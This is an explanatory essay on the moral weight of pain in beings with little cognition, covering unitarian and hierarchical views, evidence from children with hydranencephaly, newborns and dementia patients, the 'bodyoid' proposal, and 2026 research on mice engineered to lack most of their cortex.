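# The moral status of beings engineered or injured to have low intelligence but a full capacity for suffering

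## What the question is and the terms it needs

Philosophers disagree about what makes a being matter morally for its own sake. Some think it is the ability to feel, above all to feel pain, while others think it is intelligence or some part of it, such as self-awareness or the ability to act on reasons. Typical adult humans have both, so considering them does little to settle which one matters morally. Philosophers therefore turn to beings that have little intelligence but can feel a great deal. These include real beings, such as people with severe brain injuries and animals altered in laboratories, and imaginary ones, such as a human designed before birth to have the mind of a much simpler creature.

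Suppose boiling water spills over the forearms of two people. Their burns are equally deep, and their pain is equally intense, equally unpleasant, and equally long-lasting. One has typical human intelligence. Engineers gave the other the intelligence of a cow before birth. A nurse has only one dose of painkiller. Is one person's pain worse than the other's, and does anything about the pain itself give the nurse a reason to choose the person with typical intelligence?

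The answer bears on how people treat animals and each other. Laboratories use primates in painful and often lethal research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* points out that cognitively disabled people may take part in potentially harmful research only if they are likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and a legal representative consents. These rules protect even people who understand no more of the study than a primate would, so intelligence alone cannot justify the difference in treatment. This is the core of what philosophers call the argument from species overlap. Few people want to remove the difference by protecting humans less. The philosopher Jeff McMahan reports in *Eating meat* (2019) that none of his students has been willing to accept that the suffering of adults born with severe cognitive impairment matters less.

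### The terms

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2026) discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's definition of it as the capacity for "valenced" conscious experience, where valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. A creature that saw colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient in this sense. Cognition, or intelligence, covers the abilities to reason, plan, remember, use language and think about oneself. Both sentience and cognition come in degrees, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* notes, so a theory that bases moral status on either one also needs a threshold for how much is enough.

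A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Someone who breaks a coffee mug may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the mug (the example is from Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*). Some philosophers think moral status comes in degrees and call the highest degree, or at least the one typical adult humans have, full moral status. Moral weight is how much a being's welfare counts compared with another's.

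Capacity for welfare is how good or bad a being's life can go. Rethink Priorities define it as the range from the best welfare open to that being down to the worst. People often confuse it with moral weight, but the two are different. Suppose one animal's welfare can run from −100 to +100 and another's only from −20 to +20. Both can have a pain of −10, and the ranges alone don't determine whether those two pains count equally. Rethink Priorities restrict the concept to the normal variation of a species, and deliberately leave out animals that someone has altered to feel far more or far less. That makes sense for dividing a budget between chickens and fish, but not for assessing an engineered human, for whom the relevant range is the one that remains after the engineering. The upper limit of that range is probably lower, since the person can't enjoy novels or pursue long projects, while the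 lower limit is probably the same, at least for bodily pain.

"Person" is a technical word in this literature. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, uses it for any individual above some threshold of psychological capacity, with at least minimal self-consciousness and rationality. The threshold applies regardless of species, so an ape might be a person and a newborn baby might not. The engineered human with the burned arm is a person in the everyday sense but not in this one. Saying that the beings with full moral status are persons does little to identify them. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) points out that working out who is a person is just as hard as working out who has full status.

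### How much the same pain counts

The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan named the two main positions in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. On the unitarian view, all beings with moral status have the same status, so similar harms count equally whoever suffers them. On the hierarchical view, which Kagan holds, status has levels, and the same harm counts for more when done to a being with higher status. On both views, animals matter morally.

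If the pain of each burn has a value of −10, a unitarian counts both in full. A hierarchist multiplies each by a weight for the sufferer's status, say 1 for the typical human and 0.1 for the engineered one. *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death* (McMahan 2015) uses the figure of 0.1 for animals, purely as an illustration.

| | Pain felt by each | Typical human's pain counts as | Engineered human's pain counts as |
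| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unitarian | −10 | −10 × 1 = −10 | −10 × 1 = −10 |
| Hierarchical | −10 | −10 × 1 = −10 | −10 × 0.1 = −1 |

For the unitarian, the nurse has no reason to favor either patient. For the hierarchist, the dose should go to the typical human, even if that person had only a mild scald of −2, because the engineered human's burn counts as only −1. Ten engineered humans with the full burn would balance one typical human with the same burn.

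Only the ratio of the weights matters for choices like these. McMahan dislikes fractional weights because they suggest that some suffering matters less than its badness for the sufferer. He suggests setting the lowest weight at 1 and giving beings of higher status more, so that a person might have a weight of 2. That may be a more decent way to put it, but the painkiller goes to the same patient whether the weights are 1 and 10 or 0.1 and 1.

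Kagan argues for a hierarchy of moral standing. The features that give a being standing come in degrees, and some beings have more of them than others. Those with more should count for more, unless there is some special explanation to the contrary. The argument is quite persuasive for a person and a fly, since the person plausibly has more of everything that could matter, but the engineered human is a harder case. If sentience alone gives a being its standing, this human has as much of the relevant feature as anyone, as far as pain goes. The argument then gives a reason to count this human for less only if cognition is also among the grounds of standing. Kagan thinks it is. According to Rethink Priorities, he grounds standing in the capacity for welfare and the capacity for rational choice. He accepts that humans with very severe cognitive impairments will then count for less, and he admits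 that most people will find this hard to accept.

On a sentience-based account of the burns, equal suffering counts equally, whatever the sufferer's intelligence, while on an intelligence-based account the same suffering matters more in a more intelligent being. The choice of account can make a large practical difference. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the principle that the concern a being is owed is proportional to its capacity for states such as pleasure and pain. If an insect has even a millionth of the human capacity, then the roughly 10<sup>19</sup> insects alive are together owed as much concern as ten trillion humans, over a thousand times the present human population. A principle that tied rights to conscious practical deliberation would not have this result for insects.

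People can easily mistake a disagreement about how bad a pain is for one about how much it counts. McMahan lists three ways intelligence can affect how bad a pain is. Pain may keep a person from work, thought and company that a simpler being would never have had. It may also do damage for years afterwards, as childhood abuse often does. Finally, understanding can make pain worse or better, depending on whether the sufferer expects it to get worse or to stop. A patient who knows that a painful procedure is short and worth having is better off than a dog at the vet. Rethink Priorities uses this example to argue against the assumption that more intelligent animals always suffer more.

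Unitarians can accept all of this. Peter Singer, the best known of them, thinks a human dying of cancer probably suffers more than a mouse, because the human anticipates and remembers more. His claim is about the amount of suffering, before any weighting for moral status. In the burn case, the −10 stands for the felt pain alone and leaves out the other effects, so any remaining difference must come from status.

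### Suffering, killing and creating

The question "Does intelligence matter morally?" combines at least three questions: how bad it is for a being to suffer, how wrong it is to kill it, and whether it is wrong to bring it into existence. Intelligence may be relevant to one of these but not another.

McMahan once had kidney stones, and the pain was so severe that he could not think. He supposes that a dog could have an almost identical experience, and that a stranger who can relieve only one of them tosses a coin and helps the dog. McMahan thinks he could complain that the stranger owed some partiality to a fellow person, or that the pain was harming him more in other ways. He doubts that he could, in good faith, complain that the stranger had ignored his higher moral status.

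In the second example, a 20-year-old needs an organ within twelve hours. The surgeons could take it from a healthy young pig with ten years to live, or from a dying patient who has a few days left and refuses to be killed. The pig would lose far more good life, and the human organ is slightly more likely to work. McMahan still thinks the surgeons should kill the pig, and that seems right.

Such judgements may arise partly because death is less of a loss to some beings. On the account of death in McMahan's 2015 essay, how bad it is to die depends on how much good life one loses and on how closely one's present mind is connected, through memory, desire and intention, to the later self who would have enjoyed it. A being that lives mostly in the present has only weak connections to its later self, so its loss counts for much less. Its present pain still counts in full, because its present self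 is the one suffering. McMahan tests the account on an animal that will soon die painlessly unless it is given a treatment that causes a few days of moderate suffering. If treated, it would then have five neutral years followed by ten very good ones. The account can imply that it is better to let the animal die.

In the reverse case, where the rescue would bring a few pleasant days, five neutral years and then weeks of agony, the account can favour saving the animal, because the agony is as remote as the happiness was. McMahan concedes that this seems quite counterintuitive.

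A unitarian about pain can think, as Singer does, that killing a person is worse than killing a cow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* notes that a stronger reason to save a human than a rabbit from death does not show that the human has higher status, because the human may have more to lose. It also describes a possible view on which there is a moral presumption against hurting a chicken but none against killing it. James Rachels went further and argued that each characteristic matters for particular kinds of treatment, so the ability to feel pain is what counts against torture, and autonomy is what counts against coercion.

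McMahan is not convinced that the questions are so separate. Suffering is bad in itself, whereas death is bad mainly because of the good life it prevents. He argues that it would be odd if status gave a being extra protection against losing something good but none against enduring something bad. He also imagines beings that feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires or intentions, and finds it hard to believe that hurting one is as bad as hurting a person to the same degree. He is inclined to think that an animal's suffering matters less than a person's equal suffering, though he cannot believe that it matters much less.

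The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks. Killing the dying patient is so clearly wrong at least partly because the patient refuses. If respect for refusals explains the extra protection, that protection belongs to beings who can refuse, and it need not mean that their burns hurt more or matter more. The second argument is an intuition about a very strange creature, and a committed unitarian will not share it.

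Whether it was wrong to create the engineered human is a separate question. Someone could believe that its pain counts in full and that killing it painlessly would be less wrong than killing a person, and still not know whether the engineers wronged anybody. Two standard problems about creating people bear on this question.

The non-identity problem arises when an act determines who will exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that a child conceived even slightly later, or in a different way, would very probably have been a different child. If a choice leads to someone whose life is hard but worth living, and who would otherwise never have existed, the choice seems to harm nobody, even where it looks plainly wrong.

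*A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* states the procreation asymmetry as two separate claims. The first is that we have a strong moral reason not to create a life if it would be miserable. The second is that the happiness a life would contain gives us no moral reason to create it. Frick (2014) defends both claims in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, while McMahan, in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, doubts that anyone can justify the asymmetry in this strong form.

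### The assumption behind the cases

In all these cases, "a full capacity for suffering" has to mean something like the capacity to feel bodily pain, and perhaps immediate fear, as strongly as anyone else would. It can't cover every kind of suffering, because some kinds depend on intelligence. A human with a cow's mind would not dread an operation next spring, which requires a concept of the future, or feel humiliation, which requires some idea of how one looks to others.

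Whether a full capacity for suffering can survive a loss of intelligence is partly an empirical question about brains. Rethink Priorities quotes the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, who thinks that greater cognitive capacities amplify pain and pleasure. It also describes the opposite speculation. Pain teaches animals what to avoid, and slow learners may need more intense pain to learn, in which case humans might on average feel the least intense pain of any animal. Neither idea comes with measurements, and both concern differences between species, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a human brain loses some of its functions.

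If the engineered human's burn felt like −4 and the typical human's like −10, unitarians and hierarchists would both give the painkiller to the typical human, and the case would no longer distinguish the two views.

A thought experiment can stipulate that the pains are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on cognitive disability similarly stipulates a group of humans who lack self-consciousness or practical reason, without claiming that any particular person belongs to it. Disability scholars object that readers will apply the conclusions to actual people anyway, and the philosopher Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that anyone fits the description. The objection is fair. Nobody can stipulate what a real patient feels, and the best evidence about that comes from people whom illness or injury has left with very little cognition.

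## Patients with little cognition: does their pain remain?

The closest real counterparts to the engineered human with the burned arm are children with hydranencephaly. They are born without most of the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain on which reasoning, planning and language depend. Often a stroke in the womb destroys the tissue, the body absorbs it, and fluid fills the space inside a normally shaped skull. The brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, survives. *Hydranencephaly*, a medical review, gives a rate of about 1 in 5,000 continuing pregnancies, while *Unveiling what is absent within*, a report on anaesthetising one patient, gives fewer than 1 in 10,000 births. Many of the children die within months, but some live for decades.

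If pain needs a cortex, children with hydranencephaly can't feel any, and doctors have often assumed that they don't. In 1994 a medical task force gave hydranencephaly as an example of the vegetative state, in which a patient wakes and sleeps but is aware of nothing. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reports that staff are sometimes surprised when parents ask for pain relief for a child who is crying during an invasive procedure.

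### What the children do

The neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues examined four such children at home for *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999), and judged all four to be conscious. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* describes one of them, a girl whose brain a neurologist had compared to a reptile's. She was five when Shewmon first visited her, and she smiled at his friendly overtures and looked at objects he brought close to her. She often cried during sad songs, and she disliked the noise of vacuum cleaners.

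Merker, a neuroscientist, spent a week in October 2004 with five families whose children were between ten months and five years old, and recorded four hours of video. The children smiled and laughed when pleased. When upset, they fussed, arched their backs and cried, to varying degrees. Some had learned to switch on a favourite toy.

Merker's sample of nine children was small, and he observed everyday behaviour rather than testing responses to pain. *Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) provides more evidence, from a survey of 108 caregivers recruited through a parents' support group. Of the 92 who answered the question about pain, 96% said that their child felt it, the most one-sided result in the survey. Of 85 written answers about how the child showed pain, 70 mentioned crying or something similar, and a few mentioned stiffening, grimacing or flinching. Two thirds of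 caregivers had seen signs of fear or dislike.

In the same survey, most caregivers said their child did not understand speech, and 86% said the child used no words meaningfully. Only 37% thought the child anticipated events, such as a regular television programme.

Parents may read too much into their children's behaviour. Aleman and Merker note that hopeful parents could easily have exaggerated when asked whether they had ever seen their child turn to, touch or rub a part of the body that hurt. Of those who answered, 91% said no. This is good evidence that the parents reported behaviour honestly, but weaker evidence about what the children feel. A parent who hears a child cry after an injection will naturally infer pain, and whether the crying involves felt pain is the point in dispute.

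### Feeling or reflex

Merker's argument that the brainstem can support feeling starts from brain surgery on awake patients. In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper treated severe epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic, talking to the patients as they worked. They reviewed 750 such operations and were struck that patients stayed conscious even while the cortex was being removed. Their electrical probes also accidentally set off every kind of seizure except absence seizures, in which a person goes blank for a few seconds and then carries on. Penfield and Jasper inferred that consciousness depends on a mechanism below the cortex, in the upper brainstem.

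According to Merker, that mechanism in the upper brainstem combines information about where things are around the body, what the body needs, and which movements are possible to select the next action. Merker thinks consciousness exists to make this integration possible. On this view, the cortex makes the contents of consciousness much richer but does not create consciousness. Animal experiments fit the account fairly well. After surgeons remove the cortex, rats and cats can still climb, groom, mate and care for their young, and they can learn where to find food in a maze.

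Merker's article appeared with 27 commentaries, and according to Science News, nearly half agreed that consciousness is rooted in the brainstem. Among the others, the neuroscientists Susanne Watkins and Geraint Rees doubted that any single brain region could be sufficient for consciousness. They also pointed out that children with hydranencephaly usually keep small remnants of cortex, which might produce whatever awareness they have.

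Merker replies that the scraps of cortex often include some visual cortex but hardly ever include auditory cortex, so if they explained the children's sight and hearing, the children should see better than they hear. But the children hear well and see badly. In the survey, 93% of caregivers said that their child could hear, and only 31% gave an unqualified yes for sight. The condition leaves the hearing pathways of the brainstem intact but often damages the optic nerve, so the state of the lower structures predicts the children's abilities better than the state of the cortex does.

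This seems right for hearing, but it doesn't settle the matter for pain. The part of the cortex most closely tied to the unpleasantness of pain is the anterior cingulate, on the inner face of the frontal lobes. In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), Pierre Rainville and colleagues put volunteers' hands in painfully hot water and used hypnotic suggestion to make the pain feel more or less unpleasant, while its reported intensity stayed much the same. Activity in the anterior cingulate rose and fell with the unpleasantness. Merker mentions that midline tissue reaching into this general area sometimes survives in hydranencephaly, and *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes a remnant of frontal lobe on a scan from Shewmon's study. Surviving tissue may not work, since under the microscope it often turns out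 to be scarred or disconnected. Still, a sceptic could accept everything Merker says about hearing and maintain that only the children who have kept some working midline cortex suffer.

Two further cases count against the sceptic, though neither is decisive. In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper described a girl who had no neural tissue above the thalamus, the relay station on top of the brainstem, and whose thalamus did not work. She smiled in the ordinary human way. The second case involves the insula, a region of cortex that some researchers regard as the seat of bodily feeling. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* quotes an interview with a patient in whom a viral infection had destroyed the insula on both sides. The patient reported having a sense of self, and responded to a request to imagine having somebody else's mind by asking when the brain transplant had taken place. The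 article acknowledges that this case refutes only the theory that feeling depends on the insula. The rest of the patient's cortex could still have produced these answers.

A more basic doubt is that all this behaviour might occur without any experience. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini cites blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can still tell what is there and where. If the brain can process sight unconsciously, perhaps it can also produce crying unconsciously. Merker answers that the best-studied blindsight patient often reports being aware of "something" in the blind area.

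Merker's other argument is that the children have absence seizures. Parents notice the child go blank and then come back, and Merker asks what the child could be coming back to, if not consciousness. This is suggestive, but an unconscious system could also have "on" and "off" states. The children's range of behaviour is better evidence. A reflex gives much the same response to the same stimulus, whereas these children respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar voices, cry at some songs and not others, and learn which switch works a toy. By the standards people apply to babies and dogs, these children feel things, and anyone who disagrees needs to explain why different standards should apply to them.

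The timing of cortex loss matters a good deal. An adult who loses most of the cortex on both sides usually falls into a vegetative state. Merker's explanation is that an adult brainstem has come to rely on input from the cortex and breaks down without it, while a brainstem that never had such input develops to work alone. If so, a human designed from conception to lack a cortex would be more likely to feel pain than an adult who lost it through injury. Whether these injured adults feel pain is still an open question. Demertzi (2012) reports that some scholars consider suspected pain a reason against keeping such patients alive, while others think it only raises the question of how much painkiller to give.

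### Pain that patients cannot report

Hydranencephaly is an extreme case, and children with it cannot report how much anything hurts. Larger groups of people have reduced or undeveloped cognition but a mostly intact brain, and researchers have compared their responses to pain with those of other adults.

Until the 1980s, surgeons commonly operated on newborns with a drug to paralyse the muscles and little or no anaesthetic. Anaesthetics were dangerous for small babies, but doctors also wrongly believed that babies could not feel much. Babies' nerves lack much of the fatty sheath, myelin, that covers many adult nerves, and many doctors took this to mean that pain signals could not get through. K. J. S. Anand and Paul Hickey rebutted this argument in *Pain and its effects in the human neonate and fetus* (1987). They pointed out that thin fibres with little or no myelin carry pain in adults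 too, and that missing myelin only slows a signal, which has a shorter distance to travel in a baby.

Anand had by then helped to run a small trial, *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). Sixteen premature babies had an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. All received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, and eight also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The eight without fentanyl had much larger surges of stress hormones during surgery and more complications afterwards. The trial showed that the babies' bodies reacted strongly to surgery and that a painkiller could reduce the reaction. It did not strictly prove that they were in pain, because a stress hormone is not a feeling. The usual signs of pain were missing because the paralysing drug kept the babies from moving or crying.

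Brain imaging came much later. For *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (2015), Sezgi Goksan and colleagues scanned ten newborns and ten adults while pressing a blunt rod against the sole of the foot. Eighteen of the twenty brain regions that became active in the adults also became active in the babies. The babies' brains responded to a weak poke about as much as the adults' brains did to one four times as strong, which suggests that babies are more sensitive. But the poke was too mild to wake sleeping babies, so the study is evidence about the brain mechanisms of pain more than about suffering.

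People with intellectual disability had a similar reputation for not feeling pain, partly because of how researchers measured thresholds. In the common method, a heated plate on the skin gets steadily hotter until the person presses a button. Anyone who is slow to press seems to have a high threshold, because the plate keeps heating in the meantime. In the journal *Pain*, Ruth Defrin and colleagues (2004) compared this method with one that doesn't depend on reaction time, in which each temperature is fixed and the person says afterwards whether it hurt. With the second method, people with mild intellectual disability had lower heat-pain thresholds than the comparison group, meaning they were more sensitive.

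Defrin and colleagues later filmed more than a hundred people with different degrees of intellectual disability as they received flu injections. Many of those with severe or profound disability went still instead of grimacing or pulling away. A nurse scoring their faces for signs of pain would have given them low scores. Freezing is a common response to threat in mammals, and it seems a poor basis for concluding that someone feels nothing.

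The results for dementia are less consistent. In *Pain threshold and tolerance in Alzheimer's disease* (1999), Fabrizio Benedetti and colleagues found that patients began to feel pain at about the same level of stimulation as healthy people of their age but tolerated more before asking to stop. The patients with the worst cognitive decline tolerated the most. For *Pain sensitivity and fMRI pain-related brain activity in Alzheimer's disease* (2006), Leonie Cole and colleagues scanned the brains of fourteen patients and fifteen healthy older people while pressing on their thumbnails. The patients' brains responded at least as strongly as those of the healthy people, and for longer, including in regions linked to how unpleasant a pain is.

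Tolerance may be partly a decision, which would reconcile the two studies. To say "stop", a person has to keep track of how long the pain has gone on and expect it to get worse. A patient who cannot do that may let the pain continue without feeling it any less. Benedetti's patients may also have minded the pain less. The two studies don't rule this out, particularly as the patients in the scanner had to be well enough to follow instructions.

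| Group | Measure | Compared with other adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newborns | Brain response to a poke on the foot | Similar regions, stronger response |
| Mild intellectual disability | Heat-pain threshold, without reaction time | More sensitive |
| Alzheimer's disease | Pain threshold | About the same |
| Alzheimer's disease | Pain tolerance | Higher |
| Alzheimer's disease | Brain response to pressure | At least as strong |

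These studies were small and tested short, mild pains, and none of the participants had as little cognition as a child with hydranencephaly. But if pain generally faded as intelligence fell, some of these measurements should show it, and only the tolerance measurements do.

### Three layers of pain

"Pain" covers at least three things here, and low cognition need not affect them all equally. The first is detection. When boiling water lands on a forearm, nerve endings fire and the arm jerks away, a reflex the spinal cord can produce without the brain. The second is the felt unpleasantness, which Rainville's hypnotised volunteers could turn up and down. The third is suffering that extends over time, such as remembering the last burn, dreading the next change of dressings, or wondering whether the hand will ever work again.

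Merker borrows a "scale of sentience" from Indian tradition that makes a similar distinction. It rises from merely registering something, through "I am affected by this which is so", to a final stage of recognising oneself as the one affected. Merker counts every stage as conscious and regards the last as a luxury that a few big-brained species enjoy some of the time. A being could be badly affected by a burn without ever reaching the final stage.

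Low cognition has no obvious effect on detection, which depends mostly on the nerves and spinal cord. It plausibly reduces suffering over time, though perhaps by less than one would expect, because pain can have lasting effects even on someone who can't recall it. Anna Taddio and colleagues studied 87 baby boys in *Effect of neonatal circumcision on pain response during subsequent routine vaccination* (1997). At four or six months, boys who had been circumcised without anaesthetic reacted more strongly to the needle than uncircumcised boys, and those who had received an anaesthetic cream fell in between. None of the circumcised boys could have consciously recalled the operation.

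The thought experiments require pain that feels unpleasant, and the evidence for that is indirect. Evidence from children with hydranencephaly makes it likely that pain can feel bad to someone with hardly any cognition. The studies of newborns and of people with dementia or intellectual disability give no sign that pain generally feels less bad to them. Nothing so far shows that a burn that is −10 for a typical adult would also be −10 for a human with a cow's intelligence, and no existing instrument could show this. So a being roughly like the imagined one is probably possible, but it remains a stipulation that its pain would be exactly as bad as a typical adult's.

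### Bodies grown without the parts that feel

In *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, Stanford academics Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi (2025) proposed creating human bodies with neither cognition nor pain, which they called "bodyoids". Scientists would start from stem cells, use genetic techniques to stop the brain from developing, and perhaps grow the body in an artificial uterus. The bodies could supply organs for transplant and stand in for people and animals in drug tests, and animal bodyoids could supply meat. They argued that the idea deserves exploring but left open whether anyone should carry it out.

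A bodyoid is meant to feel no pain, unlike the engineered human with the burned arm, who has little cognition and all of the pain. But a slightly flawed design would produce something very like that human. The proposal is to leave out the neural parts that allow people "to think, be aware, or feel pain", so the outcome depends on identifying those parts correctly. Suppose the engineers leave out only the cortex and keep the brainstem, because it keeps the body breathing and its heart beating steadily. If Merker is right, the result would be like a child with hydranencephaly, able to suffer when used for organ removal and drug tests. It could not object in words, and staff who believed that it felt nothing would have little reason to give it an anaesthetic. They could dismiss its crying as a reflex, as doctors once did with newborns.

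The safer design would leave out the upper brainstem as well. That is harder because the system Merker describes extends into the base of the forebrain, close to structures that govern temperature, hormones and growth. It may still be possible. In First Things' *Zombie Bioethics*, the physician Aaron Kheriaty writes that the bodies of brain-dead patients on ventilators heal wounds and fight infections, and that the children among them grow in proportion. Kheriaty uses these facts to argue that such patients are not really dead, but the facts also suggest that a body may not need a brain that can feel to be medically useful, provided that machines do some of the brain's work.

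Kheriaty would oppose a bodyoid even if it certainly felt nothing. He thinks it would be a profoundly disabled human being, designed to be defenceless so that others could exploit it. Charlesworth and colleagues worry that bodyoids might lower the standing of real people who lack consciousness, but reply that a very lifelike mannequin is still not a human. Kheriaty answers that nobody wants to run drug trials on mannequins, and that bodyoids are valuable to medicine because they are living and human. This is a good answer to the mannequin comparison, but it doesn't establish that a bodyoid has moral status, because a human kidney kept alive for transplant is also living, human and useful, yet it can't be wronged.

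Matthew Nelson supplies the missing premise in Catholic World Report's *The use of human “bodyoids”* (2025). He argues that every living human body has a rational soul and is therefore a person, whatever its brain can do, and that nobody may use a person merely as a means. On this view, moral status depends on neither sentience nor intelligence, so better engineering could not meet the objection. Readers who do not share the premise about the soul have less reason to accept the conclusion, but they still have reason to worry that a brainstem might be enough for feeling, and to worry about children already born without a cortex. Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, asks what care would respect those children's human rights, given that they seem capable of both joy and suffering. An industry that depended on the view that a body without a cortex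 feels nothing would have a financial interest in how that question is answered.

No one has announced a human bodyoid as of late 2026. In March, *MIT Technology Review* reported that a start-up, R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless human clones". The company responded that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture, does not make the large structures the media had imagined, and does not work with live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) points out that the response never addresses whether the reporting was accurate. Research on the component technologies continues. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* (Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues, 2026) examines which features of lab-grown embryo models call for supervision. Research has gone further in animals. *Human brain tissue grows and connects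 inside engineered mice* (Delange, 2026) reports that researchers have implanted human brain tissue in mice engineered to lack a cerebral cortex.

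## Mice engineered to lack most of their cortex

The mice come from a study that Konstantin Kaganovsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Nature* on 16 September 2026. The team bred them to make space in the skull for human brain tissue, not to find out whether an animal with half a brain can suffer. But the mice had lost some of their cognition and possibly none of their capacity for pain, and the team compared them with ordinary mice on tests that included responses to heat and touch. Evidence about children born without a cortex comes mostly from their families' reports, so a controlled comparison is valuable, even in a very different animal.

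### Removing one cortex and growing another

Scientists can rarely study living human brain tissue, so many work with cortical organoids, pea-sized clusters of neurons grown from human stem cells. In a dish, an organoid has no blood supply or sensory input, and it eventually stops developing. Transplanting it into a rodent helps, but human brain cells develop at least 20 times more slowly than a mouse's, according to Sergiu Pașca, the study's senior author, in NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026). By the time the human cells have grown a few millimetres, the mouse's own neurons have formed most of the available connections.

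Kaganovsky and colleagues removed this competition by deleting a gene in mouse embryos that controls the formation of the cerebral cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory, according to Cottier's *Transplanted human ‘mini brains’ mesh with mouse minds* (2026). The mice were born with about half the normal brain volume and some 14 million fewer neurons. The team called them "apallial", after the pallium, the mantle of tissue that includes both regions. The mice lacked almost all of their cortex, according to Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026). They kept the structures below the cortex, including the brainstem, which Merker thinks is enough for feeling.

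Some of the mice then received human tissue. EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice’s Cortical Tissue* (2026) reports that each pup received four organoids when it was between 5 and 17 days old. Two months later, scans found a surviving graft in 25 of 29 mice. In a separate group of 14, the grafts grew almost fivefold over the following month. In seven mice scanned at three months, human tissue made up 91.9% of all the tissue in the skull that counted as cortex.

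The graft is less like a replacement cortex than that figure suggests. The four organoids grew to about four million neurons in total, fewer than a third of the number the mouse had lost, and they did not form the orderly layers of a normal cortex. Their fibres reached as far as the spinal cord, and Stanford Report describes the connections as "working". But Simon Schäfer, who studies organoids at the Technical University of Munich, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice* that the study documents the anatomy of the connections well but does not show that they function. EconoTimes likewise reports that the paper leaves open whether electrical activity in the graft ever reached the mouse's own circuits, so Schäfer's reading seems safer.

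### What the mice could still do

The researchers compared apallial mice, apallial mice with human grafts, and ordinary mice as controls. All three groups moved about fairly normally, with some differences in coordination. Pașca told NPR that nobody watching the apallial mice would guess that half of the brain was missing.

The apallial mice did worse on memory. One test used a Y-maze, which has three arms. In the usual version, a mouse explores freely, and an ordinary mouse tends to choose the arm it visited least recently. This requires working memory, because the mouse has to remember where it has just been. The control and grafted mice did better than chance, but the apallial mice did not. In spontaneous behaviour, the grafted mice fell between the other two groups.

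Pașca suggests that the human cells may be restoring some of the lost functions. That is possible, but the maze result is weak evidence for it, because one group can beat chance and another fail to even when the difference between them is small. The graft might also help without taking part in cognition, for example by releasing substances that keep the surrounding mouse tissue healthy. According to EconoTimes, Kaganovsky and colleagues say that their results don't establish whether the human neurons were necessary or sufficient for any particular behaviour.

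The ungrafted apallial mouse is the more useful animal for thinking about moral weight. It has less cognition than an ordinary mouse because of a known, deliberate change to its brain. To be a real counterpart to the engineered human, it would also have to feel pain as much as an ordinary mouse does.

### Pulling a paw away

All three groups withdrew from heat and touch in much the same way, which is the finding most relevant to that question. In such tests, a researcher typically warms the sole of a mouse's paw with a beam of light, or presses a fine filament against it, and records when the mouse pulls the paw back. If the loss of cortex had dulled the nerves, the apallial mice should have been slower or less sensitive. They weren't, so they could still detect potential harm and respond to it.

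The mice's withdrawal responses do not show that they still felt pain, because the spinal cord can produce such a response by itself. People whose injuries have completely cut off the lower spinal cord from the brain may still jerk a foot away from a pinprick they can't feel. Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, argues that similar withdrawal in the mice does not establish that the felt or emotional side of pain was unchanged. Lavazza also argues that nobody can assume the reverse, because both the cortex and deeper structures may contribute to conscious pain.

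In an older experiment, reported in *The affective component of pain in rodents* (2001), Joshua Johansen, Howard Fields and Barton Manning injected an irritant into rats' paws while the rats were in one compartment of a box. Ordinary rats later avoided that compartment. Rats with damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate, the region whose activity tracked unpleasantness in Rainville's volunteers, reacted to the injection as strongly as the others but later avoided the compartment much less. They could still learn to avoid a place where they had received an unpleasant drug, so the damage had not simply stopped them from learning. The most natural explanation is that the injection bothered them less, even though their immediate reaction was just as strong.

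The apallial mice's withdrawal responses would look normal if they had lost no felt pain, and probably even if they had lost all of it, so the result barely favours either hypothesis.

Better tests would be to give apallial mice the same choice of compartments, or to offer them a painkiller and see whether they take more of it when they are injured. Francis Colpaert and colleagues found in *Opiate self-administration as a measure of chronic nociceptive pain in arthritic rats* (2001) that arthritic rats drank more of a fentanyl solution than healthy rats did. Both methods require the animal to remember where the pain happened or which bottle helped, and apallial mice have poor memories. If a mouse walked back into the compartment where it was injected, it might not have minded the injection, or it might have forgotten it. Staying away would be more informative, because the mouse would have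 to have both disliked the injection and remembered it. Apallial mice might remember well enough for the compartment test to work, since rats without a cortex can learn where to find food in a maze.

### When the usual signs of distress disappear

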